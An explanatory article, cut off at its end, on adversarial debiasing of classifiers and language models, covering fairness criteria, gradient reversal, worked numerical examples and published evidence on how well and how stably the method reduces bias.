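# Adversarial debiasing and the evidence on whether debiasing language models works

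## Background: what biased predictions are and how they are measured

Adversarial debiasing trains machine-learning models so that their predictions depend less on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, gender or age that should not affect a decision. During training, a second network learns to predict the attribute from what the model has computed, while the model learns to make the attribute harder to predict. Researchers developed the technique between 2015 and 2018. It is one of many methods called debiasing.

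The usual worry behind these methods is that a model trained on past decisions will repeat them. The standard example is Amazon's résumé-screening system, which was trained on data from years of mostly male hiring and learned to penalize terms more common in women's applications (Leininger, Veit et al., *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, 2026). Amazon dropped the system. Roughly, a model's predictions are biased if they, or their errors, differ between groups in a way that the task does not justify. People disagree about what counts as a justification, so they use several different measures of bias.

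### How a text classifier works

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam", or the occupation of the person a biography describes. In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of classifying a film review as positive or negative. They represent the review with six numbers, including its counts of positive words (3) and negative words (2). The classifier multiplies each number by a weight (2.5 for positive words, −5.0 for negative ones), then adds the products and a constant to get z = 0.833. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts this sum into a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. Because this is above 0.5, the classifier labels the review "positive".

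Training finds the weights using examples with known labels and a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the model gave a review a 0.70 probability of being positive, the loss is about 0.36 if the review is positive and about 1.2 if it is negative. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. For this simple classifier, the entry for a weight is (predicted probability − true label) × feature. With a true label of 1 and three positive words, that is (0.70 − 1) × 3 = −0.9. The negative sign means that a larger weight would lower the loss, so the training algorithm raises the weight a little and moves on to the next example. This loss has no term for gender or race, so if a feature that carries information about gender helps to predict the label, training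 increases its weight as it would for any other useful feature.

Current systems use an encoder, usually a large neural network, instead of features chosen by hand. The encoder turns the text into a representation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a small classifier turns the representation into a label. During training, the gradient passes back through the classifier into the encoder, so both can change together.

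A language model fits the same scheme because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, predicting the next word is classification, with every word in the vocabulary as a possible class. Developers first pretrain the model on this kind of task with very large amounts of text. They can then adapt it by fine-tuning (training it further on labeled examples of the task at hand) or by prompting (describing the task in words without changing the model's weights). Bias can therefore come from the pretraining text, the task's labels, or both, and a method that addresses one source may not affect the other.

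### Why deleting the attribute fails

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects "fairness through unawareness", which means deleting the protected attribute from the input, because other features usually make the attribute predictable. A feature that helps predict the attribute, as a person's college or dialect can, is called a proxy.

Many weak proxies can together reveal a sensitive attribute that has been deleted from the data. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such visit reveals almost nothing about a person, but a browsing history contains many similarly weak signals. If independent, normally distributed features each differ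 in mean by a fifth of a standard deviation between two equally large groups, one feature identifies a person's group correctly 54% of the time, and a hundred together do so 84% of the time. A classifier that used the attribute before it was deleted can therefore reconstruct it from the remaining features and make much the same predictions.

Text is full of weak proxies, and some are hard to anticipate. Leininger and colleagues had language models write German résumés for 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles, each paired with 40 different names. They then removed the names, neutralized gendered word forms and trained a simple classifier to predict the gender of the missing name. The classifier was right for 82.5% of the résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the signal came from near-synonyms. For example, *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral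 word for a specialist, appeared more often in résumés written for women's names. Whether a name was German or Turkish was nearly unpredictable. Leininger and colleagues caution that being able to predict gender from a résumé is not itself evidence of discriminatory hiring.

Other proxies are obvious to human readers. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, then asked language models to infer each candidate's ethnicity and gender. The models did so almost perfectly. Languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, while the models inferred gender mostly from activities and hobbies. The test was easy because the résumés were synthetic and Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped markers. Still, deleting such markers is awkward because a second language or a robotics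 club can be a qualification as well as a proxy.

### Three criteria of fairness

Removing the protected attribute from a classifier's input may not make its predictions unbiased, so we can also check its decisions for bias. In an invented example, 200 people apply for a job, 100 in group A (Z = 0) and 100 in group B (Z = 1), where Z is the protected attribute. Y = 1 means that an applicant is qualified, and Ŷ = 1 means that the classifier accepts them.

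| | Qualified, accepted | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, accepted | Unqualified, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Group B | 24 | 6 | 7 | 63 |

The base rate, meaning the share of a group that is qualified, is 60% in A and 30% in B.

Demographic parity holds when the prediction is statistically independent of the protected attribute:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1)

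The classifier accepts 60 of the 100 applicants in A and 31 of the 100 in B, so it misses demographic parity by 29 percentage points.

Equalized odds, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues proposed, compares only people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The classifier accepts 48 of the 60 qualified applicants (y = 1) in A and 24 of the 30 in B, so the true-positive rate is 80% in both groups. It also accepts 12 of the 40 unqualified applicants (y = 0) in A and 7 of the 70 in B, which gives false-positive rates of 30% and 10%. The classifier therefore fails equalized odds, because an unqualified applicant from A is three times as likely to be accepted as one from B.

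Equality of opportunity, a weaker criterion from the same paper, keeps only the condition on qualified people:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = 1)

Here it holds exactly, at 80% on each side. The same 200 decisions are fair by one criterion and unfair by the other two.

Now suppose the classifier makes no mistakes. It accepts the 60 qualified applicants in A and the 30 in B. Equalized odds and equality of opportunity both hold, since every qualified applicant gets in and no unqualified one does. But demographic parity fails by 30 points, and a perfectly accurate predictor will violate it whenever base rates differ. To satisfy demographic parity here, the classifier would have to make errors. If it accepts 45 from each group, it must reject 15 qualified people in A and accept 15 unqualified people in B. No other shared acceptance rate produces fewer than these 30 errors.

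Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, and add that the criterion also lets a firm choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same proportion of each. Their argument assumes that Y is the truth, which is plausible for loan repayment. But if Y records whom past managers promoted, a model can satisfy equalized odds perfectly while reproducing the managers' prejudices. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use Y. The counts alone can't show which situation applies, since Hardt and colleagues prove that cases with different causes, which people might well judge differently, can produce identical joint statistics of attribute, outcome and prediction.

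### Bias in Bios: a task with a protected attribute

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built a data set that many later tests of debiasing rely on. They collected 397,340 short English biographies from a public crawl of the web, covering people in 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). They removed the first sentence of each biography, which names the person's occupation, and the classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest. The protected attribute is gender, which they inferred from the pronouns and treated as binary.

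Their measure is the gap in true-positive rates. For gender g and occupation y,

Gap(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | G = other, Y = y)

which is the equality-of-opportunity comparison, made once for each occupation. Surgeons show how it works. A classifier that uses only which words occur in a biography recognized 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 points for women. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data and only 11.6% of those whom the classifier recognized. A recruiter searching with such a tool would thus start from a pool even more male than the profession. The pattern was general: the smaller the share of women in an occupation, the worse the classifier did on women relative to men, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86 across three kinds of classifier.

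De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test, which compares a model's outputs on two inputs that differ only in words that signal the protected attribute. They removed first names and swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he". Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier.

Deleting names, pronouns and titles from the biographies made the gaps smaller with almost no loss of accuracy. But large gaps remained in some occupations, and the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74. At least part of the reason is that other words in the biographies act as proxies for gender. On a sample balanced by gender and occupation, new classifiers still predicted gender from the scrubbed text with an accuracy of 65.5% to 68.2%. They relied partly on words such as "husband", "mother" and "women", but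 so many other words correlate with gender that deleting them all was not feasible.

Occupation classification provides a known true label, a protected attribute and enough data to measure gaps precisely. It differs from hiring, because failing to recognize a surgeon means that a search tool doesn't list that person, but nobody in the study lost a job.

### Leakage, guardedness and the meanings of "debiased"

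Predicting gender from scrubbed biographies is an example of a more general test. After a model is finished, a researcher trains a fresh classifier, called an attacker or a probe, to predict the protected attribute from the model's representations. Leakage is how much better than chance the attacker does. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) reports it as accuracy above 50%, and by this measure the scrubbed biographies leak 15.5 to 18.2 percentage points. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image representations, instead uses the probability that the attacker ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, minus 0.5.

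An attacker that fails may simply be a weak one. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) therefore defines guardedness relative to a family of classifiers: a representation guards an attribute if no classifier in that family can predict it. For linear predictors there is an exact condition, which *LEACE* (2023) proves. Let h be the representation. No linear predictor of Z achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if

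E[h | Z = 0] = E[h | Z = 1]

Linear guardedness requires the two groups to have the same average representation, which is a much weaker condition than having the same distribution. Suppose h is a single number that is always 0 for group B, and −1 or +1 with equal probability for group A. Both averages are 0, so linear guardedness holds, but squaring h always distinguishes the groups. He and colleagues therefore also test nonlinear attackers.

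Leakage concerns what a representation contains, whereas bias measures concern associations or behavior. Researchers divide bias measures into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. An intrinsic measure is calculated from the model's representations or word probabilities, without any task. The most common one for word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers, is the Word Embedding Association Test. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a comparison of average similarities, such as whether male words lie closer to career words and female words closer to family words. An extrinsic measure is calculated from the model's behavior in a task. The same paper gives the example of a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the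 farmer, and the measure is how many more errors the system makes on such sentences than on the same ones with "he". *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) applies the same division to newer models, in which a word's representation depends on the sentence around it. The true-positive gap in Bias in Bios is extrinsic, and *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) uses the data set to measure extrinsic bias in five fine-tuned language models.

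When a paper calls a model "debiased", it can mean that the protected attribute is gone from the representation, that the score on some bias benchmark fell, or that decisions about people became fairer by a stated criterion. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. Bias in Bios found that scrubbing narrowed the gaps between men and women, but an attacker could still predict gender for about two biographies in three.

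## 2015 to 2018: training a model against an adversary

### From domain adaptation to fairness

Adversarial debiasing began as a method for domain adaptation, which means carrying a model over from a source domain, where the examples have labels, to a target domain, where they have none. For example, a network trained to read handwritten digits on a plain background makes many mistakes when the background is a color photograph. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) added a second classifier that learns to predict which domain an image comes from, using the network's internal representation of the image. They trained the encoder, which produces this representation, to raise the second classifier's loss while lowering the digit classifier's loss. If the two domains look alike in the representation, a digit classifier that works on one should work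 about as well on the other. On the digits with photographic backgrounds, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on that domain's own labels. The method failed on a harder adaptation, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers.

Replacing the domain with a protected attribute turns this into a fairness method. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, did so a year later. They took the idea from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer paper on the same technique. Their system has four networks: an encoder and three others that work from its representation. A decoder reconstructs the input, a predictor predicts the label, and an adversary predicts the protected attribute. One loss combines their results:

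L = α·C + β·D + γ·E

C is the reconstruction error and E is the loss on the label. D is the adversary's loss with the sign reversed, so it grows as the adversary gets better. The constants α, β and γ set how much each part counts. Training adjusts the adversary's weights φ to raise L and all the other weights θ to lower it:

min over θ, max over φ: L(θ, φ)

This is a minimax problem. With D alone, the encoder could solve it trivially by giving everyone the same representation, which would reveal nothing about gender or race but would be useless for any task. The label loss E rules this out, and the reconstruction error C keeps information that other tasks might need.

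Edwards and Storkey aimed for demographic parity and proved an upper bound on the parity gap based on leakage. Any classifier that uses the representation can also be used to guess the protected attribute. In the hiring example above, the classifier accepted 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 31 of 100 in group B. Someone who guesses "A" for every accepted applicant and "B" for every rejected one is right about 60 + 69 = 129 of the 200 people, or 64.5%. That is 14.5 points above chance, exactly half the parity gap of 29 points. So if the two groups are equally large and the best attacker beats chance by 5 points, no classifier in the attacker's family can have a parity gap above 10 points. However, the bound depends on the best attacker in the family, and the adversary produced by training may be far from the best.

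Edwards and Storkey tested the method on two data sets. Adult contains census records of 45,222 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. Diabetes contains about 100,000 hospital records, and the task is to predict whether a patient will be readmitted, with race as the protected attribute. They scored each model by its accuracy minus t times its parity gap, for values of t from 0 to 3, and compared their models with an earlier method that sorts people into clusters which reveal little about the attribute. The adversarial models scored better at every t on both data sets, and the difference was statistically significant for most values of t. In these tests they measured only the predictor's decisions and did not train a new attacker on the finished representations.

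### One training step

Most later work uses a simpler objective, without the decoder. Let θ be the weights of the encoder, ψ those of the label classifier and φ those of the adversary. L_Y is the loss on the label and L_Z the adversary's loss on the protected attribute:

min over θ and ψ, max over φ: L_Y(θ, ψ) − λ·L_Z(θ, φ)

Because L_Z has a minus sign, maximizing over φ makes the adversary as accurate as possible. The encoder has to lower L_Y and raise L_Z, and λ sets how much weight raising L_Z gets. Current papers still write the objective in nearly this form, for example *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026).

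Edwards and Storkey solved their version by alternating: one batch of examples updates the adversary, the next updates everything else. Ganin and Lempitsky had found a way to do it in a single pass. Between the encoder and the adversary they placed a gradient reversal layer, R, which two equations define:

R(h) = h (forward pass)

dR/dh = −λ·I (backward pass)

Here I is the identity matrix. The layer leaves the representation h unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. No mathematical function does both, so Ganin and Lempitsky call R a "pseudo-function", but implementing it takes only a few lines of code.

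In an invented example of one training step, the input x and the representation h are each a single number, with h = w·x. The label classifier computes σ(a·h) and the adversary computes σ(b·h). The current weights are w = 1, a = 1 and b = 2, and the training example is a person with x = 1, Y = 1 and Z = 1.

On the forward pass, both classifiers receive h = 1. The label classifier gives a probability of σ(1) = 0.731 that Y = 1, and the adversary gives a probability of σ(2) = 0.881 that Z = 1. The backward pass first computes the gradient for each classifier's own weight, which is the classifier's error times h, or −0.269 for a and −0.119 for b. Both gradients are negative, so both weights rise and both classifiers become more accurate on this person.

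Each classifier's gradient for h is its error times its weight, which gives −0.269 for the label classifier and −0.119 × 2 = −0.238 for the adversary. With λ = 1, the reversal layer turns −0.238 into +0.238, and the encoder receives the sum of the two gradients, −0.031. At a step size of 0.1, w rises from 1 to 1.003. Without the layer, the sum would be −0.507, w would rise to 1.051, and the representation would reveal more about Z than before. With λ = 2, the sum is +0.208 and w falls to 0.979, which makes both Y and Z harder to predict.

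An encoder that outputs a single number can only trade one aim against the other. If it outputs hundreds of numbers, training can shrink the parts that mostly reveal Z and keep the parts that mostly help with Y. When the same information does both, λ determines whether training keeps it.

Early in training the adversary's predictions are mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually from 0 to 1. Their formula gives about 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 instead of −λ, and λ weights the adversary's loss. The encoder still receives the same gradient, but λ now also scales the adversary's own gradient, so under plain gradient descent the adversary learns more slowly when λ is small.

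Gradient reversal is still used partly because it is convenient. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a model pretrained on many prediction tasks, each with a different feature as the protected attribute. One prediction head behind a reversal layer works for all of the tasks, whereas separate adversaries would have to be refitted for each one.

### The adversary's data decides the criterion

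Edwards and Storkey wanted demographic parity, and most early work either did the same or named no fairness criterion. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, showed that the choice of examples for the adversary determines which criterion the model is trained toward. The adversary does not have to train on the same data as the rest of the model. Developers at Google, where Beutel and colleagues worked, often know the protected attribute for only a few users, so the adversary will usually train on a small subset of the data.

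Their example is a system that flags dangerous content and should not be biased by topic. If the adversary is trained on both dangerous and harmless items, the encoder has to remove topic information from all of them, which pushes the system toward demographic parity. If the adversary is trained only on harmless items, the encoder has to remove topic information only from those. This pushes the system toward equality of opportunity for harmless items, and the system can still use topic-specific signs of danger, such as particular slurs.

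Beutel and colleagues tested adversarial training on the Adult income dataset, using data in which 30.6% of men and 10.9% of women earned over $50,000. Without an adversary, their network was 82.3% accurate and had a parity gap of 19.1 points. The share of people it classified correctly differed between men and women by 5.9 points among high earners and 10.8 points among low earners. They then gave the adversary only high earners, only low earners, or equal numbers of both, and trained each version ten times. Training the adversary on high earners narrowed the gap among high earners most, and training it on low earners narrowed the gap among low earners most. Using a mixture improved every measure.

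The balance between men and women in the adversary's data mattered at least as much. With equal numbers of each, the adversary had a much larger effect on fairness, and results varied less from run to run, though accuracy fell further. The amount of data mattered less, and in most cases 500 examples, about 1.5% of the training set, had a clear effect.

Balancing the adversary's data can also change which fairness criterion it enforces. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of high-earning men, low-earning men, high-earning women and low-earning women. Income then carries no information about gender, so even a perfectly accurate prediction of income would not help the adversary predict gender. In the real population, the same prediction would violate demographic parity by almost 20 points, so an adversary trained on the balanced sample does not enforce demographic parity there.

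Beutel and colleagues note that hiding an attribute in the representation is a stricter requirement than making the outcomes fair, and that it may reduce accuracy more. In 2018 researchers took two approaches. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* kept the adversary on the representation, but used loss functions designed to guarantee particular group fairness measures. One advantage is that other people can reuse the representation, and in the paper's experiments both its usefulness and its fairness could transfer to new tasks. The other approach attached the adversary to the prediction instead of the representation.

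### An adversary on the prediction

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, took this second route, and theirs is the version that software toolkits later adopted under the name. Their predictor can be any model trained by gradient descent. The adversary never sees its internal representation, only its output, and what else the adversary sees depends on the criterion:

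- For demographic parity, it receives the prediction Ŷ alone.
- For equalized odds, it receives Ŷ and the true label Y.
- For equality of opportunity, it receives Ŷ, and trains only on examples with the relevant true label.

Here Ŷ means the probability that the model computes, since a bare yes or no would not let a gradient through. Giving the adversary Y is what makes equalized odds possible. If high earners are mostly men, the adversary can predict gender fairly well from true income, and no change in the predictor will stop it. The predictor can only make sure that Ŷ adds nothing to what Y already reveals. (Their Definition 2 has a misprint at this point: it conditions on Ŷ where it should condition on Y.)

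The adversary trains in the ordinary way. The predictor's weights W follow a rule with three terms. Let p be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to W, and a the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. The training algorithm moves W against the direction

p − proj_a(p) − α·a

where proj_a(p) is the part of p that points along a. The term −α·a does the same work as gradient reversal and raises the adversary's loss. The projection term is new.

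An example with two weights shows why the projection is needed. Let p = (2, 3), a = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection, the direction is (2, 3) − (1, 0) = (1, 3), and moving against it lowers the first weight. The adversary's loss rises with that weight, so lowering it makes the protected attribute easier to predict. The prediction term pushes the weight down with a strength of 2, and the adversarial term pushes it up with a strength of only 1. The projection removes the 2, which leaves (0, 3) − (1, 0) = (−1, 3), so the first weight and the adversary's loss both rise. The second weight falls as before, so the prediction loss still falls, but by about 7 times the step size instead of 11. An α above 2 would also have worked here without the projection, but the value needed changes at every step. With the projection, any positive α is enough if the steps are small.

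The projection alone is not enough either. It is meant to stop the predictor's updates from lowering the adversary's loss, but each gradient is only an estimate from a small random batch of examples. Zhang and colleagues expect that without the −α·a term, errors in these estimates would still end up lowering that loss.

### Why chance performance implies fairness

The method treats predictions as fair if the best possible adversary cannot use them to guess the protected attribute Z better than chance. Zhang and colleagues prove this with entropy, which measures uncertainty. H(Z) is the lowest average loss anyone can achieve when predicting Z without further information, and H(Z | Ŷ) is the lowest for someone who knows the prediction Ŷ. The two are equal if Z and Ŷ are independent, and otherwise H(Z | Ŷ) is smaller. So if an optimal adversary that sees Ŷ still has a loss of H(Z), Ŷ and Z are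 independent, which is the definition of demographic parity.

In the hiring example, with 100 applicants in each group, H(Z) = 0.693. An optimal adversary given only the acceptance decisions reaches a loss of 0.650, and the difference is due to the 29-point parity gap. For equalized odds, the baseline is H(Z | Y) = 0.647, the loss of an optimal adversary given only who is qualified. This is lower than H(Z) because applicants in group A are more often qualified. Adding the decisions reduces the loss to 0.630, because unqualified applicants from A are more likely to be accepted than those from the other group. Equalized odds would require these two losses to be equal. Both differences look small compared with the unfairness they result from, so an adversary that falls slightly short of the optimum could miss it.

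The result depends on the adversary being optimal and weakens if it is not. Zhang and colleagues show that if the adversary is a linear regression, success against it proves only that the prediction has no linear relationship with Z. Linear guardedness has the same limitation.

A separate proposition gives conditions under which training reaches such a state. It assumes that the adversary's loss is smooth, convex in the adversary's own weights U (shaped like a bowl) and concave in the predictor's weights W (like a bowl turned over). Some weights W₀ must make the predictor give everyone the same output, and some weights U₀ must make the adversary ignore that output and do as well as it can without it. Finally, training has to converge, to weights W* and U*. Then

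L_A(W*, U*) = L_A(W*, U₀)

so the adversary gains nothing from seeing the prediction. The proof closes in from both sides. The loss on the left cannot be higher than the one on the right, or the adversary would still be moving toward U₀. Nor can it be lower, or the predictor could raise it by moving toward W₀.

The projection term also affects where training can stop. What remains of p after the projection is perpendicular to a, so the three terms can add up to zero only if a is zero. At that point, no small change in W would raise the adversary's loss. Plain gradient reversal can also stop where p = λ·a, a compromise at which the adversary may still beat chance.

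Zhang and colleagues concede in a footnote that most uses of neural networks do not satisfy these assumptions. The propositions describe what follows if training converges with a strong enough adversary, but they do not show that training will converge this way.

### A toy example and word analogies

Their first experiment uses invented data, in which the right answer is easy to work out. Each person belongs to group r = 0 or r = 1 with equal probability. A hidden quality averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The model receives r and a noisy measurement u of the quality, and must predict whether a second noisy measurement is above zero. The second measurement is above zero for 50% of group 0 and 76% of group 1.

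An ordinary logistic regression learned roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r). If scores above 0.5 count as a yes, it predicts yes for 50% of group 0 and 92% of group 1, which exaggerates a real difference. Deleting r would not remove the difference, because u is a proxy for r. Adding an adversary trained for demographic parity changed the model to roughly σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). Since u is on average one unit higher in group 1, subtracting r gives both groups the same distribution of u − r, and the model now predicts yes for 76% of each.

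The method therefore used the protected attribute, with the opposite sign, to cancel the proxy. For two people who both have u = 1, the ordinary model gives a score of 0.67 to the one from group 0 and 0.80 to the one from group 1, while the debiased model gives them 0.77 and 0.65. The debiased model equalizes group outcomes by treating people with identical measurements differently, which some would object to in a real decision.

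The other small experiment concerns word analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to what?" The usual method with word embeddings is to compute the vector v = she + doctor − he and find the nearest words. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to learn a direction w and subtract from v its component along w. The adversary had to predict from the result how far the correct answer lies along a "gender direction", which they derived from ten pairs of male and female words. Without the adversary, w was almost perpendicular to the gender direction, with an inner product of 0.08, but training with the adversary raised this to 0.55.

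The completions for "doctor" changed from a list beginning with "nurse", "nanny", "fiancée" and "maid" to one beginning with "nurse", "obstetrician", "pediatrician" and "dentist". "Nurse" stayed first because it was already the nearest neighbor of "doctor" in these embeddings. The model still completed "man is to woman as he is to" with "she".

This evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues report the completions of only one analogy and give no score for the whole test set. The direction the model removed, w, was also only loosely related to gender. It had a length of 0.96, so if the gender direction has length 1, as is usual, their inner product of 0.55 puts them about 55 degrees apart.

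### The Adult results

The main experiment uses the Adult dataset, with equalized odds between men and women as the goal. The predictor is a logistic regression on nearly all the columns, including sex. The adversary first pushes the predicted probability toward 0 or 1 by a learned amount, so that it can use the yes-or-no decision as well as the score. It then combines the result with the true label to predict sex.

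Zhang and colleagues trained the model once with the adversary and once without, and published the full counts of right and wrong predictions for 16,281 people. The figures below are computed from those counts.

| | Women, without adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, without adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False-negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
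| Predicted to earn over $50,000 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Of those, actually do | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| Total errors | 385 of 5,421 | 576 of 5,421 | 1,891 of 10,860 | 1,949 of 10,860 |

The method worked by its own criterion. The gap in false-positive rates shrank from 6.7 points to 0.5, and the gap in false-negative rates from 8.2 points to 1.1. Neither remaining gap is statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. Lemoine, Zhang and Mitchell (2018) say in the abstract of the published version that the model "maintains accuracy while ensuring equality of odds", which is a little stronger than these numbers support.

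Debiasing equalized the false-negative rates almost entirely by making the model miss more high-earning men. Without an adversary, the model missed 44.9% of high-earning women and 36.7% of high-earning men. With one, it missed 222 more of the men and found only two more of the women, 327 instead of 325 out of 590. The false-positive rates converged because the model wrongly predicted a high income for 193 more low-earning women and 164 fewer low-earning men.

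Suppose a bank offered a credit card to everyone the model predicts to earn over $50,000. After debiasing, a net 222 fewer men who earn that much would get the offer, and a net two more women who do would get it. Most of the new offers to women would go to women who earn less. Before debiasing, about three in four people predicted to be high earners were high earners, among both women and men. Afterwards, this was true of 77.5% of the men and only 51.1% of the women. Equalized odds does not account for this difference, and a bank that noticed it would have a reason to trust the model's positive predictions less for women.

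The model also did not reach demographic parity, which was not its goal. It predicted a high income for 21.9% of men and 11.8% of women. The gap fell from 17.2 points to 10.0, but men were still nearly twice as likely as women to be predicted a high income. In the data, 30.0% of the men and 10.9% of the women earned that much.

### Unstable training

Zhang and colleagues write that their method is "hard to get right and often touchy". With the wrong settings, training quickly diverged. At first it also tended to get stuck at solutions closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They improved training by increasing the adversarial weight α with the square root of the number of steps, while shrinking the predictor's step size in proportion to one over that number. This increased the adversary's influence relative to the task, but each update still became smaller.

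Edwards and Storkey had reported similar trouble and explained part of it. A nearly perfect adversary has almost no error, so the gradient it passes back is close to zero and the encoder learns almost nothing from it. If the adversary is too weak, its gradient has little to do with the protected attribute. They tried pausing the adversary's training whenever its accuracy rose above 90%, and pausing training of the other networks when it fell below 60%. This sometimes helped.

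Users today get much the same advice. In the documentation of AllenNLP's *adversarial_bias_mitigator*, a version of Zhang and colleagues' method for language models, the developers call training adversarial networks "extremely difficult". They recommend small steps for both networks, and faster learning for the adversary if the predictor gets too far ahead. *Adversarial Mitigation*, the guide to the version in the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, warns of mode collapse, in which the predictor gives everyone the same answer.

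Fairlearn's worked example on Adult shows how much tuning can matter. With demographic parity as the goal and default settings, the model predicted a high income for 51.5% of men and 2.1% of women. After tuning, the gap was 12.7 points, at an accuracy of 80.1%. The guide correctly presents this as a much lower disparity, but the measure ignores which group is favored, and that had reversed. The tuned model predicted a high income for 25.7% of women and 12.9% of men, although in reality men are almost three times as likely to have one.

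Larger comparisons suggest that such behavior is common. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments with several methods that build fairness into training. For most methods, a larger fairness weight reliably gave fairer predictions. For adversarial debiasing, the results were scattered and changing the weight did not control them, even though the team used gradient reversal to make training more stable. But an adversary does not always make training unstable. The method from *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, which also uses one, had the steadiest fairness scores of all during training.

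*Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran this benchmark with more settings, and its results were partly more favorable to adversarial debiasing. When the researchers searched over settings and kept the best models, several methods did about equally well on nearly every data set. With large batches and a high learning rate, adversarial debiasing gave good fairness scores where most of its rivals failed to converge, and it was nearly as fast as ordinary training. But its predictions for individuals varied more from one model to another, which average scores don't show. Among models of similar accuracy on the Adult data set, with race as the protected attribute, the share of people whose prediction differed between models was 17% for ordinary training and 47% for adversarial debiasing, the highest of the eight methods. With adversarial debiasing, the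 outcome for nearly half the people could therefore depend on which of these models a developer kept.

A more recent test was less favorable to adversarial debiasing. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that it reached 81.6% accuracy on the Adult dataset, with an average parity gap between men and women of 16.3 points (± 7.5). A simple penalty on the parity gap did better, with 82.4% accuracy and a gap of 1.3 points. Models with no debiasing had a gap of 16.7 points in Han and colleagues' experiments, so on average the adversary may have barely reduced the gap. The paper's team was proposing a competing method and had little reason to tune adversarial debiasing as carefully as Ganesh and colleagues did. Still, developers who want demographic parity on tabular data now have alternatives that are easier to control.

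In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tested whether adversarial training with gradient reversal could replace removing gendered words. They used 24,000 synthetic résumés with biographies and deliberately trained on hiring scores biased by gender, since real employers rarely have unbiased ones. With all nine text encoders, classifiers predicted gender from the original biographies with at least 97% accuracy. Removing names, pronouns and titles lowered accuracy to between 74.5% and 80.2%. Gradient reversal made the hiring scores fairer mainly for the original biographies. The researchers conclude that it can complement removing gendered words but does not replace it.

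*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) made training more stable by dampening the interaction between encoder and adversary, and it hid the attribute better than earlier training had. According to the paper, however, an encoder trained against a weak adversary may still leave information that a stronger one could find.

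## 2018 to 2021: the attribute can still be recovered

Early papers on adversarial training mostly judged it by the model's decisions or by the adversary's accuracy. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg also trained a new attacker on the finished encoder's output, a test that later papers adopted. The adversary had done no better than chance during training, but the new attacker could still predict the race, gender or age of a text's author.

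### Tweets labeled by dialect

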